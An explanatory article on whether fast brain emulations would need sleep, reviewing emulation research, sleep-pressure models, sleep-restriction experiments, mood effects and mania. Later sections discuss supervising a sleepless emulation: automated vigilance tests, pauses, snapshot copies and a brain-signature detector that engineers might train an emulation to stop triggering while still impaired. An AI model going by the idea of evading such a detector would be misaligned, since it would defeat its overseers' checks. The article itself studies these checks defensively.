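# Sleep Loss and Continuous Operation in Fast-Running Brain Emulations

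## What is a brain emulation, and why ask whether it must sleep?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain, not only its outward behaviour. Popular writing calls making one "uploading". No human emulation exists, so any claim about how one would fare without sleep is an inference from people, animals or artificial neural networks. The question is still worth asking in advance, because an emulation could run much faster than a living brain and whoever paid for the computer would have a motive to run it without sleep.

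"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biophysical detail. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely invent an answer, while an emulation would find the memory trace or report that it had none.

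The diary model could also write that it was exhausted, because its author often did, even though nothing in it had run down since the morning. An emulation that yawned would do so for the same reasons as the original, provided it was detailed enough to include those reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales, including plasticity, the capacity of connections between neurons to change. This scale runs from networks that never change to networks whose connections grow and disappear as they do in life. A model that never changed could not learn, and it is hard to see how sleep would help it.

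Subjective time is time as it passes for the emulated mind. The speed factor is subjective time divided by clock time, so at a speed factor of 1,000, 1,000 subjective hours, or nearly six weeks, pass in one clock hour. A snapshot is a saved copy of the emulation's complete state at one moment, which an operator could later use to restart it.

### The state of the technology in late 2026

The largest simulations now match the human brain in size but in little else. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion model neurons with 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each small block of brain should hold and how strongly the blocks connect, then drew the individual connections at random. To save computer memory, one of their schemes doesn't store the synapses but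 uses a random-number generator to recreate the same ones each time a neuron fires. This works only because the synapses never change. The team left out plasticity because they judged the biological evidence too thin to set its parameters across a whole brain. The model therefore has no person's memories and cannot form any.

A Stanford University team instead intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the aim as a predictive model of the human brain. If the model only learns to predict scans, it will be a simulation in the strict sense, however good its predictions get.

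Emulating one person would require a map of that person's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see synapses was about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. Proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Work on fruit flies is much further along, because researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, of the adult fly's brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom off dust, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it works. The brain is an existing model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Events in the virtual world activate the fly's sensory neurons, and the brain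 model computes a response. A few neurons that carry commands to the body then set walking speed, turning, grooming and feeding. Existing controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into leg movements, and the movements change what the fly senses next. This loop repeats every 15 milliseconds.

Eon describes the fly's vision as somewhat "decorative", since it hardly affects behaviour yet, and lists internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal change as largely missing. This implies, though Eon does not say so, that the fly cannot form lasting memories and that its brain would stay much the same from one meal to the next.

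Eon's publicity was less careful. Its chief executive seemingly confirmed on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, in a call for agreed definitions and tests. Researchers at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd experiment, described in *The digital sphinx*. They attached the connectome of a roundworm to the body of a virtual fly and trained an artificial network to link the two, and the fly walked. Walking is therefore weak evidence that a virtual fly has the right brain. One of the paper's reviewers objected that worm circuits do produce rhythms, so the result may be less meaningless than it looks. In September, after a new map of the male fly's nervous system had set off a craze for virtual flies playing video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded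 flies". *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) points out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, nor the electrical properties of the cells.

In October, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reported a stronger result. The team ran an untrained network of 172,433 fly neurons, joined to a virtual body by two fixed rules. The fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, but only 18% when the team shuffled the wiring while keeping each neuron's number of connections. The sphinx episode had shown the need for this kind of control. The team then added a rule by which dopamine weakens certain synapses, and the fly learned to avoid an odour it had previously approached. So a fly model can now learn something, but only at the one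 set of synapses where the rule applies, and the learning was specific to the trained odour only after the team reduced another class of synapse to 15% of its nominal strength.

None of these models is both large and fast. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the record speed factor for a standard benchmark network, 22.7. The network has about 77,000 neurons, the equivalent of one square millimetre of cortex. Modellers hope to reach a speed factor of 100, but adding hardware does not always increase speed. When the team went from four chips to eight, the speed factor fell to 15.6 at best. The calculations below use a speed factor of 1,000 as a round number, not as a forecast. That is 44 times the record, which was set on a network with about a millionth of the brain's neurons.

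### Why anyone wants a fast researcher

Part of the interest in fast emulations comes from people who worry about advanced AI. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion that included Sandberg, examines one proposal, from the researcher known as davidad. The usual options are to slow AI down or to speed up alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The discussion's organiser sees another option, which is to upload existing alignment researchers and "simply" run them faster. At a speed factor of 1,000, each of them would have a thousand years to work in one calendar year. There are also plans to automate this research with AI systems, but people might have more reason to trust that a mind that began as a human being wants what humans want.

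80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, which adapts its arguments from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is less optimistic about this. Emulations might well inherit human motives, but it is unclear whether those motives would survive in such a strange environment, and many humans are untrustworthy. The research could also help people build less safe kinds of AI modelled loosely on the brain. The world might also have to get through two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to something more capable.

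Sleep bears on the first of those doubts. The safety case for an emulated researcher depends on the emulation continuing to resemble the person whose brain was copied. If running without sleep disturbed its mood or impaired its judgment, the operators would quickly lose their reason to prefer it to other AI.

The discussion includes a standard argument that an emulation can leave out the brain's slow chemical processes, because people react too quickly for thought to depend on them. Davidad accepts most of this, but puts about 70% probability on the proteins in neural membranes being an obstacle and about 30% on glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, being one. The argument seems reasonable for quick thought, but it is a poor guide to sleepiness, which builds up over most of a day. An emulation built on it might leave out some of what makes a brain tired.

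### Twenty-nine seconds a night

The question is older than any of these models. In September 1999, a member of the Extropians mailing list, which was for people interested in radical life extension and uploading, asked, "Would an uploaded person need to sleep?" Sterlynne (1999) replied in *Re: Query: Sleep* that nobody could be sure, because nobody knows exactly what sleep is for and it probably does several things. Sterlynne suspected that some kinds of intelligence could do without sleep because their design would not require whatever processing happens during it, but added that such minds might not closely resemble ours. An emulation resembles a human mind by definition, so it may not be one of the minds that could do without sleep.

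Sleep takes a fast emulation very little time by the outside clock. At a speed factor of 1,000, a subjective day lasts 86.4 seconds, and eight hours of sleep take 28.8 of them. But the computer still has to simulate those hours, so sleep takes a third of the computing. 100 emulations that never slept would supply as many waking hours as 150 that did, which would be a real but not enormous saving for anyone paying for the machines.

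The third may be an overestimate on some hardware. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a fly-brain model on brain-inspired chips that ran faster than real time when few neurons were firing. On such chips, the quieter parts of sleep might take less computing time.

The speedup also means that the risk from going without sleep arrives very quickly. The best-known human record for staying awake is 264 hours, set by the American student Randy Gardner in the winter of 1963–64. An emulation running without sleep would pass it in just under 16 minutes, which could happen while its supervisor was on a short break.

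Researchers study sleep loss in people using two main designs. In total sleep deprivation, people stay awake for at least one whole night. In sleep restriction, they sleep less than they need on several successive nights, say four hours instead of eight. An emulation's operators could impose either by removing its sleep period or shortening it.

### Sleep pressure and the circadian clock

Human sleep moves between slow-wave sleep and REM sleep in cycles of about 90 minutes, with lighter sleep in between. In slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, large groups of cortical neurons alternate between firing together and falling silent about once a second. In REM sleep, the eyes dart under the lids, brain activity is similar to that of a waking brain, and most vivid dreaming occurs. Slow-wave sleep dominates the first part of the night and REM sleep the last.

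The standard account of when people sleep is the two-process model, which the Swiss sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. One process is sleep pressure, S, the drive to sleep that builds up during waking and falls during sleep. The other is the circadian clock, C, the brain's internal timer with a period of about 24 hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, sleep pressure follows two equations:

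While awake: S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀) · e^(−t/18.2)

While asleep: S(t) = S₀ · e^(−t/4.2)

S₀ is the pressure at the start of the waking or sleeping spell, and t is the number of hours since then. The constants come from a 1984 version by Serge Daan, Domien Beersma and Borbély. During waking, pressure rises quickly at first, then levels off towards its ceiling of 1. During sleep, it falls about four times as fast as it rose.

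The clock decides what level of pressure counts as too much. Sleep begins when S rises to an upper threshold and ends when it falls to a lower one, and both thresholds drift up and down over the day:

Upper threshold: H(t) = H₀ + a · C(t)

Lower threshold: L(t) = L₀ + a · C(t)

H₀ and L₀ are the average levels, and a sets how far the clock can move them. Someone who stays up all night often feels better at ten in the morning than at five because the clock has raised the thresholds, even though the pressure has kept rising.

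With the 1984 constants, S rises from about 0.09 on waking to 0.62 at bedtime in a person who sleeps from eleven to seven every night. If that person skips one night and stays up until the following bedtime, S reaches 0.90. After three days awake it is 0.98 and can barely rise further. In the model, S is therefore practically the same on Gardner's fourth day awake as on his eleventh, and about ten hours of sleep would return it to its normal waking level from either. The model also predicts that S in a person sleeping four hours a night will settle into a new, higher range within a few days, whereas measured performance keeps getting worse for longer than that. The model does well at predicting the timing and depth of sleep, which it was built to do, but it stops tracking the harm done by long wakefulness after the first few days.

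For an emulation, t would be subjective time. At a speed factor of 1,000, the 18.2 hours shrink to about 66 seconds of outside time and the 4.2 hours to about 15 seconds. Whether an emulated brain would have an S depends on how detailed the model is, since S is a curve that Borbély and his colleagues fitted to recordings of slow waves, not a substance found in the brain. An engineer who located the physical basis of S in an emulation could perhaps hold S near zero and produce a mind that never felt sleepy. That mind might be rested, or it might be tired without feeling it. The equations are not enough to tell which, because they describe how sleep pressure rises and falls but not what it measures.

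## Can a sleepless mind tell that it is failing?

People who sleep too little for many nights get steadily worse at paying attention without feeling much sleepier. If an emulation inherited this weakness, asking it how it felt would be a poor safety check. People do feel the effects of a whole night without sleep, so it may matter whether operators remove an emulation's sleep or only shorten it.

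### The vigilance test

Most of the evidence comes from the psychomotor vigilance test, a ten-minute test of sustained attention. Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues used a hand-held version in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003). The participant watches a small display. After a random wait of 2 to 10 seconds, a millisecond counter starts, and the participant presses a button as quickly as possible to stop it. The counter then shows the reaction time for half a second before the next wait begins. A response longer than 500 milliseconds counts as a lapse.

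A half-second delay would rarely matter to an emulated researcher. Sleep scientists use the test because it is very sensitive to lost sleep and because practice hardly changes the scores, so they can repeat it many times a day.

### Fourteen short nights

*The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (2003), by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, reports the best-known experiment on gradual sleep loss. They studied 48 healthy adults in a laboratory and randomly assigned 35 to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights. The other 13 stayed awake for three nights, 88 hours in all. Participants took the vigilance test every two hours while awake. They also did tests of working memory and mental arithmetic, and rated their own sleepiness.

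Lapses kept increasing almost linearly in the four-hour and six-hour groups but hardly changed in the eight-hour group. The paper's abstract compares the damage to that of up to two nights without sleep. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a summary by a scheduling company, points out that only the four-hour group got that bad, and only on lapses and working memory. The six-hour group ended up about as impaired as the sleepless group had been after one night.

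Sleepiness ratings followed a different pattern. On a seven-point scale, they rose by more than two points after three days awake and by about one point after two weeks of short nights, with most of that smaller rise coming early. The four-hour group's ratings rose no faster than the six-hour group's, though its performance was clearly worse. The comparison with total deprivation is less reliable than the rest because the team did not assign people to that group at random and all of its members were men.

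Hours awake beyond a daily limit explained the lapses better than hours of sleep lost. The four-hour group lost more sleep over two weeks than the sleepless group lost in three days, yet it performed no worse. The team estimated the limit at 15.84 hours on average, but it varied widely between people. At that average, someone who sleeps four hours a night accumulates about four excess hours a day, or 58 in two weeks, while someone who stays awake for 88 hours accumulates 72.

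Belenky and colleagues at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research found a different curve when they gave 66 people with commercial driving licences three, five, seven or nine hours in bed a night for a week. The three-hour group got worse throughout. The five- and seven-hour groups slowed down, then seemed to level off at a lower level of performance, while the nine-hour group did not change. The researchers suggest that the brain adapts to short sleep by limiting its capacity, perhaps through changes in gene expression, but they did not test this.

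A week may have been too short. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, lapses increased at the same rate in the first week whether people had five or six and a half hours a night for sleep. In the second week, that rate rose to more than two and a half times its earlier level in the five-hour group but barely changed in the other. A schedule that looked stable after one week could therefore fail in the next.

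Recovery was also slow. After the week of short nights, Belenky and colleagues gave everyone eight hours in bed for three nights, but none of the three restricted groups fully regained its original speed. Participants saw their reaction time after every button press, yet the three-hour group's sleepiness ratings returned to normal while its reactions were still slower than at the start. The five-hour group's ratings had never risen significantly, even while its reactions slowed.

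After a good night's sleep, an emulation that behaved in the same way would report that it was fine, and its operators might put it back to work too early. They could not rely on the two-process model to correct this report. Belenky and colleagues argue that models of this kind lack a component that changes over days or weeks, and that adjusting the existing constants would not supply one.

### Confidence and errors

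People's judgments of their own work are distinct from how alert they feel, and the evidence on those judgments is more mixed. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) kept 91 adults awake for a night and let another 91 sleep normally. The next day, everyone took five short tests on a phone, three times each, and rated their performance after every test. The team then checked whether people rated themselves on the same side of the median as they had scored.

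The sleepless group got this right 55% of the time and the rested group 59%. The probability that the true difference exceeds ten percentage points is under 1%, so the night awake did little damage to self-assessment by this measure. But guessing would be right about half the time, and the rested participants did hardly better, so there was little self-knowledge for sleep loss to reduce. The measure also depends on rank, so it could largely miss an error everyone made, such as underestimating how much a sleepless night had impaired them.

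Sleepless participants did rate themselves somewhat lower, so they had some idea that they were doing worse. Earlier studies, many of them small, had found that sleep loss made people overconfident, underconfident or more accurate, or had no effect. Differences in the type of sleep loss may explain some of the disagreement. Boardman (2022), a Monash University thesis, found that people became less aware of their errors after restricted sleep but not after total deprivation.

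This fits the sleepiness ratings from Pennsylvania, and it suggests that an emulation on short sleep could be harder to supervise than one with none. The sleepless one would probably deteriorate faster, but it might at least complain of sleepiness. It would lose that advantage if engineers suppressed the feeling. The stimulant modafinil may already do something like this to people, since it can leave sleepless users overconfident. Attention can slip unnoticed, and people on short sleep may also take more risks without realising it.

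### Some people cope better

Individuals differ widely from these averages, and the differences are stable. The Pennsylvania laboratory later kept 21 adults awake for 36 hours on several occasions at least two weeks apart. In the two sessions that followed a week of long nights in bed, lasting differences between people accounted for about 68% of the variation in lapses and about 90% of the variation in sleepiness ratings.

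Sleepiness, fatigue and mood varied together, but largely separately from lapses and performance on thinking tasks, so the people who felt worst were not necessarily the ones who performed worst. *Individual differences in subjective and objective alertness in sleep deprivation* (Leproult, 2003) reported from an earlier, smaller experiment that felt and measured alertness were unrelated. A supervisor who decides which of several emulations to rest by how tired each one feels could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

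People choosing whom to emulate might prefer someone who copes well without sleep. The Pennsylvania team found that age, sleep habits and personality questionnaires generally did not explain who was vulnerable, so the only dependable way to find out would be to keep the candidates awake and test them. Even then, the advantage would carry over only if the emulation reproduced whatever causes it. Copies of one emulation would presumably share the same weaknesses, and if they worked the same hours, they might begin to fail at about the same time.

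### Twenty minutes of clock time

At a speed factor of 1,000, the 14 days of the Pennsylvania experiment pass in about 20 minutes. The emulation reaches the average limit of 15.84 hours awake 57 seconds after it wakes up. If a supervisor asks how it feels and takes ten seconds to read the answer, almost three subjective hours pass in those ten seconds. A ten-minute conversation about whether to intervene would take nearly a week of the emulation's time.

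The operators could pause the emulation while they decide what to do, since its subjective time stops when the computation does. This would make slow decisions safe, but somebody or something must first notice that a pause is needed, and a human observer is too slow to do this. Regular automatic pauses would help, but they would slow the emulation somewhat.

Software could also test the emulation automatically. At this speed, a ten-minute vigilance test takes 0.6 seconds of clock time, and the software could give one every two subjective hours, or every 7.2 seconds of clock time. However, the tests would use about 8% of the emulation's working time. The operators could avoid disturbing the original by starting a copy from a snapshot and testing the copy instead, but this would increase computing costs, and they would have to decide whether to keep or end a second mind.

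They might also appoint a second fast emulation as a supervisor. It could keep up, but it would need to be well rested. A copy of the same person on the same schedule would be a particularly bad choice, because it would probably have the same lapses and be just as unaware of them.

### Reading the brain instead of asking

An emulation's operators can read the state of every modelled neuron at any moment, which is impossible with a living person, so they do not have to ask the emulation how it feels. But they would still need to know which patterns of activity were signs of impairment.

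The most developed human example is a brain-scan test for sleep loss. In *A neural signature of sleep deprivation in the human brain*, Wen, Pace-Schott and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned an initial 151 healthy young adults to a normal night's sleep, half a night's sleep or none. The next morning, each participant did tasks for 26 minutes in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The team divided the brain into 442 regions and calculated how closely activity rose and fell together in each of the 97,461 pairs of regions.

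A standard machine-learning method then found the weighted combination of these pairs that best separated the 52 people who had not slept from the 48 who had slept normally. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the brain looks more sleep-deprived. When the team tested the method on participants left out of the training, a randomly chosen sleepless person outscored a randomly chosen rested one about 91% of the time.

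The team then applied the signature, without retraining it, to scans from two other laboratories. Many of the people scanned had depression, which made no significant difference to the result.

| Participants | Score above 0.5 when rested | Score above 0.5 after a sleepless night | Higher score in the sleepless scan of the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 100 people | 14.6% | 82.7% | Not applicable |
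| First outside dataset, 68 people | 32.4% | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Second outside dataset, 54 people | 18.5% | 72.2% | 88.9% |

The last column is the most encouraging for emulations. With a single scan and a fixed cut-off, the signature would wrongly flag almost a third of the rested people in the first outside dataset. It does much better with two scans of the same person, and an emulation's operators could always keep a rested snapshot for comparison. They would have to adapt the method, since an emulation might have no blood flow to measure.

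The signature is less sensitive to smaller amounts of lost sleep. After half a night, only 35.3% of participants scored above 0.5. Among nearly 40,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, scores rose as reported sleep fell, but the correlation was weak (−0.067). After a sleepless night followed by a night of recovery sleep, scores were still higher than in people who had slept normally throughout. Wen and colleagues take this to mean that one night of recovery may not fully restore the brain's connections, though they did not show that the remaining difference was harmful.

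A supervisor would mainly want to know whether the emulation's work could be trusted, but the team trained the signature to detect lost sleep, not mistakes. In UK Biobank, its correlations with cognitive performance were below 0.04. Wen and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign that the signature is specific to sleep, but such weak correlations give no reason to use the score as a measure of competence. The correlations might be stronger among people who were seriously short of sleep, and probably few of the UK Biobank participants were. Scores also rose during the more arousing parts of a film, so an emulation might set off the alarm merely by getting excited about a result.

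The signature comes from single nights of lost sleep, and the team lists longer experiments as future work. Older brain measures failed when sleep loss continued for many nights. Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges (2003), in *Sleep debt*, examined waking theta waves, a standard marker of sleepiness, from the 14-night experiment. The three groups' lapses kept diverging but their theta waves did not, although only six people in each group had usable recordings. Slow waves during sleep, the basis of the sleep-pressure curve S, did not keep rising over the 14 nights either. These recordings alone would have suggested that the four-hour group was coping.

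Researchers could try to build a better detector by depriving an emulation of sleep, recording all of its activity, and training the detector on the emulation's errors instead of its hours awake. But the emulation may be able to suffer, and the experiment would put it through weeks of sleep loss. A detector that worked for one person's emulation also might not work for another's. Using the detector as a design target would be risky too, since engineers might produce an emulation that no longer triggers it but is still tired.

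## What does lost sleep do to mood, and why can it set off mania?

In people, sleep loss reduces good moods more than it increases bad ones, and it also causes anxiety. In a minority, most of them people with bipolar disorder, it can instead set off mania, a state of abnormally high energy and confidence. An operator watching a sleepless emulation for signs of trouble would probably look for bad temper, and could easily mistake mania for good health.

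### Less pleasure, more anxiety

*Sleep loss and emotion* (Palmer, Bower and colleagues, 2024) pooled 154 experiments with 5,717 participants. In each, researchers kept healthy people awake, shortened their sleep or woke them repeatedly during the night, then measured how they felt. The team expressed every result as a standardised mean difference, the gap between the sleep-deprived and rested averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

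| Measure | Total sleep deprivation | Sleep restriction | Repeated waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood | −0.86 | −0.56 | −0.40 |
| Negative mood | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Anxiety | 0.63 | 0.57 | No studies |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.44 (not significant) | 0.46 | Too few studies |
| Strength of reaction to emotional material | −0.53 | −0.20 | −0.36 |

If moods follow a bell curve, the average person after total sleep deprivation is in a less positive mood than about 80% of rested people and a more negative mood than about 64%.

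Part of the measured drop in positive mood is tiredness. Some of the experiments measured positive mood with a questionnaire scale for vigour, which asks people how lively and active they feel, and in those the effect of total deprivation was −1.14. In the rest it was −0.76, still nearly a large effect. *The new science of sleep*, a 2024 review, gives similar figures from other meta-analytic work, −0.94 for positive mood and 0.45 for negative mood.

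Positive mood falls early in sleep loss. Palmer and colleagues counted anyone awake for at least 18 hours as sleep-deprived, and staying up longer than that made no clear difference to positive mood. Negative mood worsened more gradually, and the effect peaked at about 60 hours.

Participants always know whether they have slept, so some may have reported the bad mood they expected. Some experiments that found little loss of positive mood also appear to have gone unpublished, but correcting for this only reduced the effect of total deprivation to −0.78. Duration is a bigger problem for emulations, because the restriction experiments typically measured mood after one or two short nights, and Palmer and colleagues found too few longer experiments to analyse. An emulation on a permanently shortened sleep schedule would soon have been short of sleep for longer than most of the participants were.

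Sleep loss also makes small difficulties harder to bear. In two laboratory experiments with 53 people in total, sleep-deprived volunteers reported more stress, anxiety and anger than rested ones after an easy set of mental tests. After a harder set, both groups felt about equally bad. A tired emulation might therefore find routine work unpleasant, which would matter for its welfare even if its work was good.

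### Does the prefrontal cortex lose control of the amygdala?

The usual explanation involves the amygdala, a region deep in each side of the brain that responds strongly to threats. The medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, is thought to damp this response. In this account, sleep loss weakens the connection between the two, so the amygdala overreacts.

The idea became popular with *The human emotional brain without sleep* (2007), by Seung-Schik Yoo, Matthew Walker and colleagues. Scientific American's *Can a Lack of Sleep Cause Psychiatric Disorders?* describes the experiment. Twenty-six students looked at 100 photographs in an fMRI scanner, beginning with dull ones, such as an empty wicker basket, and ending with burn victims. Fourteen had been awake for 35 hours, and the others had slept. Both groups' amygdalas responded about equally to the dull pictures, but the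 sleepless group's responded 60% more strongly to the gruesome ones.

In the rested students, amygdala activity rose and fell with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, but in the sleepless students it tracked activity in the locus coeruleus, a part of the brain stem that releases noradrenaline and helps prepare the body for fight or flight. Walker said people in this state can swing from annoyed to giddy within moments.

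*Sleep Debt Elicits Negative Emotional Reaction through Diminished Amygdala-Anterior Cingulate Functional Connectivity* (Motomura, Kitamura and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar result after restricted sleep. Fourteen men in Japan spent four hours in bed a night for five days and eight hours a night for another five. After the short nights, the left amygdala responded more strongly to photographs of fearful faces, but not happy ones. Its link with the ventral anterior cingulate cortex, which adjoins the medial prefrontal cortex, was also weaker, and the men in whom it weakened most reported that their mood worsened most.

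These results are fragile. The stronger response covered only eight voxels, the small blocks into which scanning software divides the brain, and the team did not correct the connection result for the number of places they searched. *Sleepiness induced by sleep-debt enhanced amygdala activity for subliminal signals of fear*, by the same team, found that the amygdala also responded more strongly to fearful faces shown too briefly to notice, but mainly in people who felt very sleepy.

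Motomura, Kitamura and colleagues tested whether the sleep people lose in ordinary life already has this effect in *Recovery from Unrecognized Sleep Loss Accumulated in Daily Life Improved Mood Regulation* (2017). Fifteen healthy men with no sleep complaints spent 12 hours in bed a night for nine nights. Their negative mood and the blood flow in their amygdalae both fell, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex became more negatively correlated with activity in the amygdala. One night without sleep returned all three measures to their starting levels.

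By these measures, the men had arrived at the laboratory in much the same state as someone who catches up on sleep and then misses a night. If that is right, the first snapshot of an emulation of someone who had been living normally would probably already carry some sleep loss. However, nine quiet days in a laboratory might improve anyone's mood, and the experiment had no comparison group that rested without the extra sleep.

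### Worse mood without the brain change

Tamm, Nilsonne and colleagues tested the explanation on more people in *Sleep restriction caused impaired emotional regulation without detectable brain activation changes* (2019). They scanned volunteers in Stockholm once after a normal night and once after about three hours' sleep. The volunteers looked at pictures, and an arrow before each one showed whether to strengthen their emotional reaction, weaken it or leave it alone. After the short night, the younger volunteers rated themselves half a point worse on a seven-point scale at weakening their reactions to unpleasant pictures.

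Among the 38 younger volunteers with complete data, the team found no significant change in the amygdala, the prefrontal regions or the link between them. The drop in self-control may also be less specific than it looks, because the volunteers gave themselves lower marks even for looking at neutral pictures. They may have felt they were doing worse at the whole task.

The Stockholm team used many of the same people in a second task, with happy and angry faces. Tamm, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *A combined fMRI and EMG study of emotional contagion*, analysed scans from 69 younger and older adults. The participants reported feeling less happy after the short night, which fits the meta-analysis, but the short night again had no significant effect on the amygdala.

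Three hours of sleep may be too mild a test, and the Stockholm team scanned people in the evening, when the circadian clock helps keep them alert. Shermohammed, Kordyban and Somerville (2020), in *Examining the Causal Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Emotion Regulation*, avoided both problems by scanning 34 people in the morning, once after a full night awake and once when rested. After the sleepless night, anxiety was higher (42 versus 32 on a scale from 20 to 80) and positive mood was lower (20 versus 24 on a scale from 10 to 50).

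Their emotional control held up better. They practised reappraisal, which means reinterpreting an upsetting picture to make it less upsetting, for example by telling themselves that help was on the way. This worked about as well after a night awake as it did after sleep, and the right amygdala was less active overall. But the volunteers reacted less selectively. A rested person's heart briefly slows at the sight of something unpleasant, but after a night awake the volunteers' hearts slowed for neutral pictures too.

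By contrast, Stenson, Kurinec and colleagues (2021), in *Total sleep deprivation reduces top-down regulation of emotion*, found that people became worse at reducing negative emotions after a night without sleep. They compared 39 people who stayed awake with 20 who slept. Their other results undermine the idea that sleep loss makes the brain overreact. The sleepless group's positive mood fell, but their negative mood did not change significantly, and they showed no special sensitivity to negative words or pictures in tests of attention, working memory and judgment.

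Sleep loss has a well-established effect on mood, but the amygdala explanation for it is still uncertain. The experiments that support this explanation are small, and several larger ones fail to find the effect. Sleep loss probably affects these circuits, since *Altered Resting-State Amygdala Functional Connectivity after 36 Hours of Total Sleep Deprivation* also describes changed connections, but researchers don't agree on how. Parts of a tired frontal cortex may also briefly show sleep-like activity.

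An engineer who strengthened the path from the prefrontal cortex to the amygdala would therefore have little reason to expect a sleepless emulation to stay cheerful. The explanation based on that path is also mostly about overreacting to threats, whereas people who lose sleep mainly feel less pleasure.

### Why a sleepless night can relieve depression

Healthy people usually feel worse after a night awake, but many people with depression feel better. Psychiatrists have used sleep deprivation as a treatment for depression since the 1970s. Patients stay up all night and through the following day. In those who respond, the depression lifts within hours, while antidepressants usually take weeks.

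In a 2017 meta-analysis of 66 studies, Elaine Boland and colleagues found a response rate of 45% in studies with a randomised comparison group and 50% in those without. The relief usually doesn't last. In a 1990 review covering more than 1,700 patients, Joseph Wu and William Bunney found that 83% of unmedicated patients who responded relapsed after one night's sleep, compared with 59% of those taking antidepressants. Even a nap can bring the depression back in some patients.

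Patients know they are receiving the treatment, so expectation may account for some of the response, but it is harder to see why its effect would wear off during a nap. Palmer and colleagues describe the evidence on the treatment as mixed and the mechanism as poorly understood. They excluded people with known depressive disorders from their analysis, but suspect that some participants had mild or past depression and that staying awake improved their mood. This might explain why their estimate for depressive symptoms after total deprivation was so uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.64 to 1.41.

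The amygdala may still play a part. In 2023 Ya Chai and colleagues reported that a stronger connection between the amygdala and the cingulate cortex after a sleepless night was associated with better mood in both healthy and depressed people. Perhaps the connection matters for mood, but sleep loss weakens it in some people and strengthens it in others. That would help explain why experiments that average across participants disagree.

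A depressed emulation might respond in the same way. Each time it slept, it would probably wake up depressed again, but if it stayed awake, its attention would fail. Its operators might wrongly conclude from its improved mood that this particular mind was better off without sleep.

### From lost sleep to mania

Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and abnormally high energy, usually lasting a week or more. People with mania talk fast, jump between ideas, overrate their own abilities, make reckless decisions and feel rested after very little sleep. Hypomania is a milder form. People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania or hypomania, and most also have periods of depression.

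The treatment of bipolar depression gives one of the few direct measurements of the risk that sleep loss will trigger mania. In 1999 Cristina Colombo and colleagues in Milan reported on 206 patients whom they had treated with three sleepless nights, separated by nights of recovery sleep. About 4.9% switched into mania and another 5.8% into hypomania. The team considered these rates similar to those for some antidepressant drugs.

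The true effect of sleep loss could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest, because some patients were taking other medication that may have protected them, and some might have switched to mania without any treatment. The patients also had recovery nights, which an emulation running continuously would not get.

In 1987, Thomas Wehr, David Sack and Norman Rosenthal of the US National Institute of Mental Health proposed that sleep loss is a "final common pathway" into mania. Psychiatrists had linked the start of manic episodes to many things, including emotional shocks, changes of surroundings and drugs. Wehr and his colleagues pointed out that these can all keep people awake. Mania also keeps people awake, so once it has started it can sustain itself.

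In a 2017 study of more than 3,000 people with bipolar disorder, Katie Lewis and colleagues found that 20% said sleep loss had triggered episodes of high mood. *Sleep quality and neural circuit function supporting emotion regulation* also cites evidence that sleep problems predict the onset of mania. But a reduced need for sleep is often one of the first symptoms of mania, so some patients may be mistaking an early symptom for the cause.

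Experiments that change sleep or light directly are more convincing. The Milan patients became manic after their doctors kept them awake, so the sleep loss clearly came first. In a small randomised trial published in 2016, Tone Henriksen and colleagues tried the reverse. They gave patients with mania glasses that blocked blue light from early evening until morning, which affects the circadian clock much as darkness does. Within a week, these patients improved far more than those who wore clear glasses. Wehr's claim that sleep loss can cause mania is well supported. His stronger suggestion, that most other triggers work through sleep loss, is plausible but much harder to test.

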